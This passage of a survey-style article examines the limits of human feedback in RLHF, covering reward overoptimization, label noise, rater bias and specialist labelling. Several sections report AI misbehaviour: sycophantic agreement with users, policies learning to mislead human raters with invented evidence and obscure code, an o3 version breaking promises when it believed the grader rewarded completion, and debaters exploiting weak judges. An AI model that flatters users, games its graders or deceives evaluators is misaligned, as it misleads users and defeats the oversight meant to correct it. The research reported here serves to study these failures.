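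Gao, Schulman and Hilton trace the two coefficients to different faults. Random noise in the reward model's scores makes part of each apparent gain false. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half the gain is real. Such simple noise slows improvement but never reverses it. The researchers attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike any in the training data, such as the very long ones a policy produces when its reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Labelling these new answers could correct the problem, but labelling the original ones more carefully would not.

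With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Using four times as many comparisons worked much better than training four times on the same ones, which gained nothing. Larger reward models also held up better. Penalizing the model for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers note that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, such as when an answer only looks right.

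*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization even in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much a policy can gain from more labels. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The highest gold score a policy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best possible gain by only about 40%, and doubling the number from there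 adds less than 3%.

The trend held when the team added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, although the formula fitted slightly less well. If flipping labels uniformly at a rate of 25% is equivalent to losing three-quarters of them, then by the same law it would reduce the gain of a project with 300,000 comparisons by less than 6%. Removing random errors from a large dataset would then bring little benefit. This estimate is rough because Aouad and colleagues used neither human labels nor trained policies, and only selected or reweighted existing answers.

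### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. Suppose a policy gives two answers equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.90 and 0.10. Both rank the pair correctly, but the gradient towards the better answer is proportional to the gap in scores, so it is 80 times as large with the second model.

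Reward variance measures how widely the scores spread across the answers the policy currently tends to give. Razin and colleagues showed that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not solve the problem, because developers commonly rescale scores before training anyway.

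The team proved that, for a simplified policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model can still score one excellent answer far above the rest, which is enough to pull the policy towards that answer. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but nearly equal scores to another's.

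This may help explain why Lee and colleagues found that policies trained with AI labels were as good as those trained with human labels, even though the reward models trained on AI labels matched human choices less often. It also means that a gain in reward model accuracy is weak evidence that better raters will produce a better policy, so developers have to train the policy to find out.

### Correcting for a known error rate

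Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call their correction for random flips robust DPO (rDPO). If L is the ordinary DPO loss for the label as given, L′ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed, and ε the flip rate, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose a quarter of the labels are flipped, and the policy's implied score for the better answer is 2.20 higher than for the worse one. The ordinary loss is 0.11 for a correct label and 2.30 for a flipped one, so it averages 0.75 × 0.11 + 0.25 × 2.30 = 0.66. That is six times the loss on clean labels, and training reduces it by shrinking the gap between the two scores.

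The corrected loss is (0.75 × 0.11 − 0.25 × 2.30) / 0.5 = −0.99 for a correct label and (0.75 × 2.30 − 0.25 × 0.11) / 0.5 = 3.40 for a flipped one. The average is 0.75 × (−0.99) + 0.25 × 3.40 = 0.11, the same as with clean labels. But the correction doubles the gap between the two possible losses, so training with it still takes more labels than training on clean data.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold labels, and the team kept only clear pairs and flipped the labels on 40% of them. They also tried an older "conservative" loss, (1 − ε)L + εL′, which makes the policy less confident but leaves the bias in place. The table gives the classifier's average score, where 1 is best.

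| Algorithm | Clean labels | 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 40% flipped, conservative loss | 40% flipped, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With DPO, the correction recovered all the performance lost to flipped labels without improving any of the labels. This is good evidence that algorithms can make up for poor raters, at least when the task is easy and the errors fit the correction formula exactly.

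The true flip rate in Anthropic's comparisons is unknown, so the team tried values from 10% to 40% and got the best results with 10%. Training Llama 2 7B with the corrected loss improved its win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. The 10% value is well below the 26% of labels that most reward models contradicted in the audit by Yeh and colleagues, possibly because many of those labels reflect taste or a choice between two equally bad replies, which do not behave like random flips.

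The correction makes systematic errors worse. If 60% of raters prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident, and the developer assumes a flip rate of 25%, the corrected estimate of the true share is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 70%. The policy then learns a stronger preference for the wrong answer than it would have without the correction.

### Weighing each rater by skill

A single flip rate treats a specialist and a careless beginner alike. A developer can instead give each rater a "temperature" t, which divides the gap between two scores before it becomes a probability:

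P(this rater prefers A to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / t).

If A scores 2.20 higher than B, a rater with a temperature of 1 chooses A 90% of the time, and one with a temperature of 5.4 chooses it 60% of the time. Training can estimate the temperatures along with the scores, so labels from erratic raters count for less.

Suppose a specialist is right 90% of the time and two beginners are each right 60% of the time. If the beginners choose one of two possible answers and the specialist chooses the other, a majority vote picks the beginners' answer, even though the specialist is more likely to be right. The specialist's accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1, and each beginner's gives only 1.5 to 1. Dividing 9 by 1.5 twice leaves odds of 4 to 1 that the specialist is right.

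The developer can even estimate these skills without gold labels, provided that the raters label some of the same pairs and make their mistakes independently. For two raters who are right with probabilities p and q,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Here the specialist agrees with each beginner 58% of the time, and the beginners agree with each other 52% of the time. Each pair's agreement rate gives one equation, so three raters give three equations. If all three raters are better than chance, the only solution is an accuracy of 90% for the specialist and 60% for each beginner. In datasets with one label per comparison, no two raters label the same comparison, so the estimates must rely on the reward model's own predictions.

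The method fails when raters share a habit. Suppose both beginners tend to choose the more confident answer, so they agree with each other 90% of the time but are still right only 60% of the time. The equations then give the beginners an estimated accuracy of 95% and the specialist 59%, so training gives most weight to the worst labels. A rater with unusual but legitimate taste would also lose influence, because agreement rates do not distinguish taste from error.

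A small set of reliable gold labels would expose the mistake. On 100 pairs with these labels, the specialist would get about 90 right and each beginner about 60. But whoever produces the labels must be able to see the flaw in the confident answer.

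## 2022 to 2026: when raters cannot see the mistake, and help from AI

Raters often miss the flaw in a confident answer, even when they can look things up. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd raters marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, though, judging by their pay, they typically spent under three minutes on two answers. The researchers then checked about 60 answers in each style themselves.

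| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, according to raters | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones (24.6% versus 12.5%), but raters reported errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often. With so few answers per style, the difference between the two error rates could be chance, and cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The gap between the raters and the researchers on assertive answers is too large to explain that way.

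Other raters scored the same answers for overall quality, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). In a separate test, a refusal lowered an answer's score far more than a factual error did. A reward model trained on such scores will therefore reward an assertive tone and penalise factual errors only lightly. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this in Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF and sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

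### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is telling users what they already believe or want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether raters had encouraged this, the team had GPT-4 describe the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using those features correctly predicted the raters' choices on new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen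 by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

In a harder test, the team prepared two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions. One corrected the user and explained why. The other was a persuasive, flattering answer that agreed with the mistake, and a reward model had picked it from 4,096 attempts. Raters without internet access usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the flattering answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

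Sharma and colleagues then used this reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model they had told to flatter. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers still agreed with the mistake. A perfect judge choosing from the same answers would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often failed to choose a truthful answer when one was available.

Raters were only part of the cause, since some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of it grew during training. The team also got the same reward model to choose flattering answers less often, without new labels, by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation. From imperfect labels, the model had evidently learned something about truth that its ordinary scores did not reflect.

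A later analysis suggests that raters sometimes had good reason to reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded answers from Anthropic's comparisons and two other datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, but the two often tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The pressure to flatter depended on the topic, the dataset and the instructions to raters.

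Developers can also try to give less weight to judgements that raters were poorly equipped to make. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely a rater's choice is likely to match what the rater values, and the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy. As with weighting raters by skill, someone must first work out which judgements to distrust.

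### Learning to look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies with imperfect rewards of this kind and tested whether people could still judge the policies' outputs.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A policy based on Llama 2 7B chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 raters with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a policy based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had gold labels for both tasks and paid more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, the raters judged answers from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which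 version had written them.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are in percentage points and come from the first and third rows. After training, raters approved wrong answers about 60% more often in relative terms, while the policies were barely more accurate.

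The raters' written reasons help to explain this. When defending a wrong answer before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or made up irrelevant evidence. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented evidence that sounded authoritative, such as statistics. The programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. In one case its program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. Raters put no less effort into checking the trained policy's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

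More time would probably have helped raters on the reading task. A passage had about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, and the gold labels came from people without a time limit. This makes the problem tractable in Casper and colleagues' terms. But the reward model in the first row had also learned from people who judged without a time limit, and its policy still fooled the hurried raters about as much as the one trained on Arena votes did.

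The programming result is less direct evidence about human labels, because Wen and colleagues had too few labels to train a reward model. They noticed that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward matched raters' verdicts almost as well as raters matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters).

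The team also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These became more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose far less than under the imperfect rewards. Most of the damage therefore came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. For the reading task, though, the experiment can't separate raters' mistakes from those the reward model added when it learned from the raters.

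### The flattering update of April 2025

A related failure occurred in a commercial product the following year, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on Friday 25 April and made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

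The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

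Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision. Users' approval had shaped the training and was then used as evidence that the training had worked, so the user trial had the same weakness as the training it was meant to check. OpenAI already had the testers' better judgement but let the approval of a larger number of users outweigh it. The company has since said that it will block a release over such problems even when user trials look good.

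A model may also learn to aim directly at its grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, giving each version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

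### Critiques written by models

Checking a reported bug is easier than finding one, so researchers have trained models to point out possible flaws and left the final judgement to raters.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested whether model-written critiques help raters find flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text. For example, one summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the kingdom was in a video game. Raters who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. People had written some of the summaries to be deliberately misleading, and assisted raters found the planted flaw in these 50% more often. The second result is more relevant here because those flaws were meant to escape notice.

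Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, whose flaws were harder to find. But Saunders and colleagues also found no clear sign that, as models grew, their ability to explain what was wrong with an answer caught up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model may therefore detect a flaw but leave it out of the critique that the rater reads.

Two years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Critiques are hard to judge when nobody knows where the bugs are, so the team had raters plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, describe them, and check that an existing critic sometimes missed them. The same raters then ranked critiques of the altered code. They could easily see which critiques had found the planted bug, so the reward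 model got much better labels. Raters agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and training on those rankings produced worse critics.

For comparison, people from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took around 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT found far more of the planted bugs, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, compared with 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own mistakes. The researchers attributed the model's advantage mainly to people's shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could beat the model, but the reviewers in this comparison were the people whose labels OpenAI was using.

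CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to mark down good code. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more false ones. When people started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. So the model found most of the bugs, and the people mainly filtered out false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help did better than people without it 60% of the time, and that the company was starting to build such models into its labelling for RLHF.

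Both projects measured the quality of reviews. Neither trained one policy on assisted labels and another on unassisted ones, so they don't show how much the better reviews would improve the finished model.

### Debate with human judges

A single critic may omit relevant information or mislead the rater. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safeguard. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, each can strengthen its case by exposing the other's errors, and a judge decides which answer is right. The method works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

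Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. Debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters had read a text that the judges could not see. Without that advantage, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

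In their own experiments, they gave the debaters no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, so the team could see whether debate corrected mistakes or created them.

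Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, a setup that Carro and colleagues compare to the position of an RLHF rater. Guessing would give 50%, and with around 100 people in each experiment, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Debate made up for low initial accuracy but did not make people reliable judges. If a project used their verdicts after debate as labels, about 42% would still be wrong.

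Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people's votes were combined with different weights. The team also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with p = 1.0 this second rise is no evidence of a real effect.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one set-up, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the second change could be chance. Even then, Claude was right far more often than the people were. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found AI judges more accurate than people, this time on disputed claims, including ones about COVID-19. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of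 the time. Debate may help people, but on these questions a developer would have got more accurate labels from AI judges alone.

The judge's task may get harder as the debaters get stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but success fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. There is also some early evidence on training with debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, while Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debaters improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit a weaker AI judge.

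### When a team does worse than its better member

A simpler form of help is to let raters question the model themselves. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while talking to a chatbot, and together they did better than either did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages were less likely to be right. This is consistent with people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the chatbot said. Such a team does better because the person knows things the model does not, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

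Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few people could answer, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, first alone and then after questioning a chatbot. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. It answered exactly three of the four correctly.

Working alone, participants were right 55% of the time. With the chatbot they reached 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answer every time. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, which added about nine percentage points to that 75%. To end up at 71%, they must also have rejected about 18% of its correct answers, which took away 13 points. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another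 40, participants had noticed it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together by asking several questions, or both.

Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before they started. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. Their confidence also predicted their accuracy less well. The chance of a £6 bonus made no difference.

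In a second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online, and half of them also had guidance from the model on how to do the research. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. Searching online does not help raters who mainly look for evidence that supports the answer.

These results match a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, and raters who compare two answers are making a decision. So for ordinary raters working with a strong model, help is most likely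 to be useful when the person brings something the model lacks, as when CriticGPT's users removed its invented bugs.

### Learning the right task from wrong labels

All this help would matter less if a strong model could see past its raters' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the role of the imperfect rater. They trained the small model on gold labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on gold labels. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

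gap recovered = (trained on weak labels − weak model) / (trained on gold labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on gold labels scores 90%, and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 75%, then training on weak labels has recovered half of the 30-point gap. If the strong model had copied all of the weak model's mistakes, it would also have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

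On a collection of standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident predictions when they conflicted with the labels raised recovery to nearly 80%. This is the best evidence for the objection that label quality need not limit a model already capable of the task. It also supports the rival view that better algorithms can partly replace better raters.

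The method did much worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, the strong model recovered almost none of the gap when its supervisor was far weaker, though it could recover more than 40% when the two were close in ability. The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF. The strong model recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and rarely more than 20% even with a supervisor close to its own ability. The objection is therefore weakest for reward modeling, the step of RLHF where human labels matter most.

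A strong model may also be more likely to reproduce human mistakes than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues point out that a strong model has been trained on a great deal of human writing and may easily predict how people will judge an answer, including their mistakes. When most raters prefer a confident falsehood, such a model can fit their labels better by learning what people find convincing than by learning what is true.

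## 2023 to 2026: who the raters are and whether their answers are their own

If a strong model can learn to predict its raters' mistakes, one remedy is to hire raters who make fewer of them. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* describes how the data companies Scale AI, Toloka and Turing began replacing low-paid online crowdworkers with specialists in science, software and finance.

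### What specialists do and earn

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and now sells training data that professionals produce. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one of these professionals, a former content marketer who uses the name Katya. An AI called Melvin interviewed her, and she then joined several hundred people who were writing sample user requests, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then checked it. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled it.

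Her next job was to rate real chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Training began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. The job made little use of her professional knowledge and put her under the kind of strain that may bias judgements.

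According to the same article, AI companies wanted professionals because chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable outside programming. A computer can test code, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies paid professionals to write tests for them.

*AI model training needs are changing* cites figures from the recruitment company HireArt that put entry-level pay for general raters in the US at $12.50 to $15.50 an hour, and pay for highly skilled specialists at more than $100. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) also gives $100 an hour or more for specialized professionals. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

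Such rates are not typical earnings. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 people a total of just over $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour, so most of them must work short hours or earn much less per hour. A professional background doesn't guarantee professional work either. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, one journalist describes being paid by the task to anonymize images and flag incorrect language.

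Ordinary rating also continues. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of raters read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They summarize what the user wants, then rate and criticize several possible answers, and part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

A specialist at $100 an hour costs about seven times as much as a general rater at $14. If both work at the same speed and the general rater makes only random errors, at rate η, it takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many general labels to match those of a flawless specialist. Buying more general labels is therefore cheaper unless the general rater is wrong more than about 31% of the time. Specialists are worth paying for mainly when general raters make systematic errors or can't do the task at all.

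Companies that sell specialist data claim much more. The Decoder quotes Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, as saying that the resulting model would beat a combination of top people in physics, computer science and data science, not just a physicist. Testing such claims would require having specialists and crowdworkers judge the same answers, then training separate models on each group's labels.

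### Specialists and crowdworkers on the same items

Several studies have at least compared labels from different kinds of raters. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and several language models answered the same 21 questions about the conversations, such as whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's feelings. Median agreement beyond chance was 0.58 between experts, 0.33 between crowdworkers and experts, and 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and experts.

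The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Neither averaging several crowdworkers' scores nor an hour of training closed the gap.

But for some conversations, the researchers also had scores from the people who had asked for support. On six of nine questions, the crowdworkers' scores agreed with the recipients' more closely than the experts' did, with a median agreement of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that both the recipients and the crowdworkers scored generously. Even so, a developer has to decide whether a label should record what experts consider good support or what the recipient felt.

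Literary judgement raises the same problem. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed readers pairs of passages in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model. The 28 specialists came from graduate writing programmes, and the 516 general readers had been to college. When the AI had only been given instructions and examples, the published odds ratios imply that specialists chose its passage as better written about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. A reward model trained on the specialists' labels would score the AI passage about 1.0 below the human one, and one trained on the general readers' labels 0.3 above.

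The specialists also agreed with each other far more (0.41 beyond chance, compared with 0.08). Because they had written the human passages, they may have favoured the kind of writing they had learned, although nobody judged their own. They chose AI passages 58% of the time once the researchers had trained a model on each author's complete works, so they were not simply hostile to AI. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that many lay readers of fiction valued readability and varied vocabulary, so their different verdicts can reflect different tastes.

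Crowdworkers also do poorly on more factual tasks, where language models can be an alternative to specialists. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowdworkers agreed with each other barely more than chance (0.07), while experts reached 0.85 after discussing their differences. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 scored above 0.70 and cost an estimated 100 to 1,000 times less than people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 crowdworkers the same written instructions that language models had followed, and the crowdworkers matched the original human coders less often than the models did. Specialists usually give more consistent labels than crowdworkers, but a language model often comes close to specialists. None of these studies trained a policy on each group's labels.

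Even specialists disagree on some questions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers to mental health messages after practising together in a 90-minute session. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers. They disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations and suicide, and least about those involving ADHD.

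One of the scales measured how clearly an answer set out the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers two points out of five, and explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave an answer four points, the first gave it two in 96% of cases, and the average of those two scores, three points, reflects neither view.

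Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such disagreements. That seems too strong for this scale. A developer could replace it with two yes-or-no questions, one about the reminder and one about the referral, and both psychiatrists would probably give the same answers. Asking raters to compare answers instead of scoring them would also help, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. But somebody would have to decide whether the reminder should be compulsory, and clinical training does not settle that.

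### Raters who use AI or choose badly on purpose

Developers who pay for human judgement may receive a language model's output instead. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate rests on only a few dozen summaries. Language models also make summarizing very easy, so the share may differ for raters who only choose between answers.

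By 2026, data companies were dismissing raters for using AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with anonymous raters who worked on OpenAI's projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One rater admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the raters, said its contracts ban language models and that it removes anyone it catches using one.

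Other raters check for AI use. An internal document calls detection software unreliable and forbids these reviewers to use it, or to use AI themselves, even for grammar. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and work that was finished very quickly. The document instructs them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use. The number of raters wrongly accused is unknown.

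Another person, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. These accounts all come from a few anonymous people and do not show how common AI use or sabotage is.

A few saboteurs would do limited damage to a large dataset. Suppose ordinary raters mislabel 20% of pairs, and 5% of raters always choose the answer they think is worse, which makes them wrong 80% of the time. The overall error rate rises from 20% to 23%, and a developer needs about 23% more labels to compensate.

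Hidden AI use is harder to average out. Raters who consult the same chatbot share its biases and agree with each other, so they would score well on checks based on agreement. Their labels might even be more accurate than the ones they would have given alone, judging by the comparisons with crowdworkers above. But the developer would be paying for human feedback and getting AI feedback, and could not use those labels to find out where people and models differ.

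### Whether there is a preference to report

An honest rater working alone may still have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, apply this finding to raters and propose four tests. Someone with a real preference should give similar scores

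- to the same answer on different occasions,
- to requests that mean the same but use different words,
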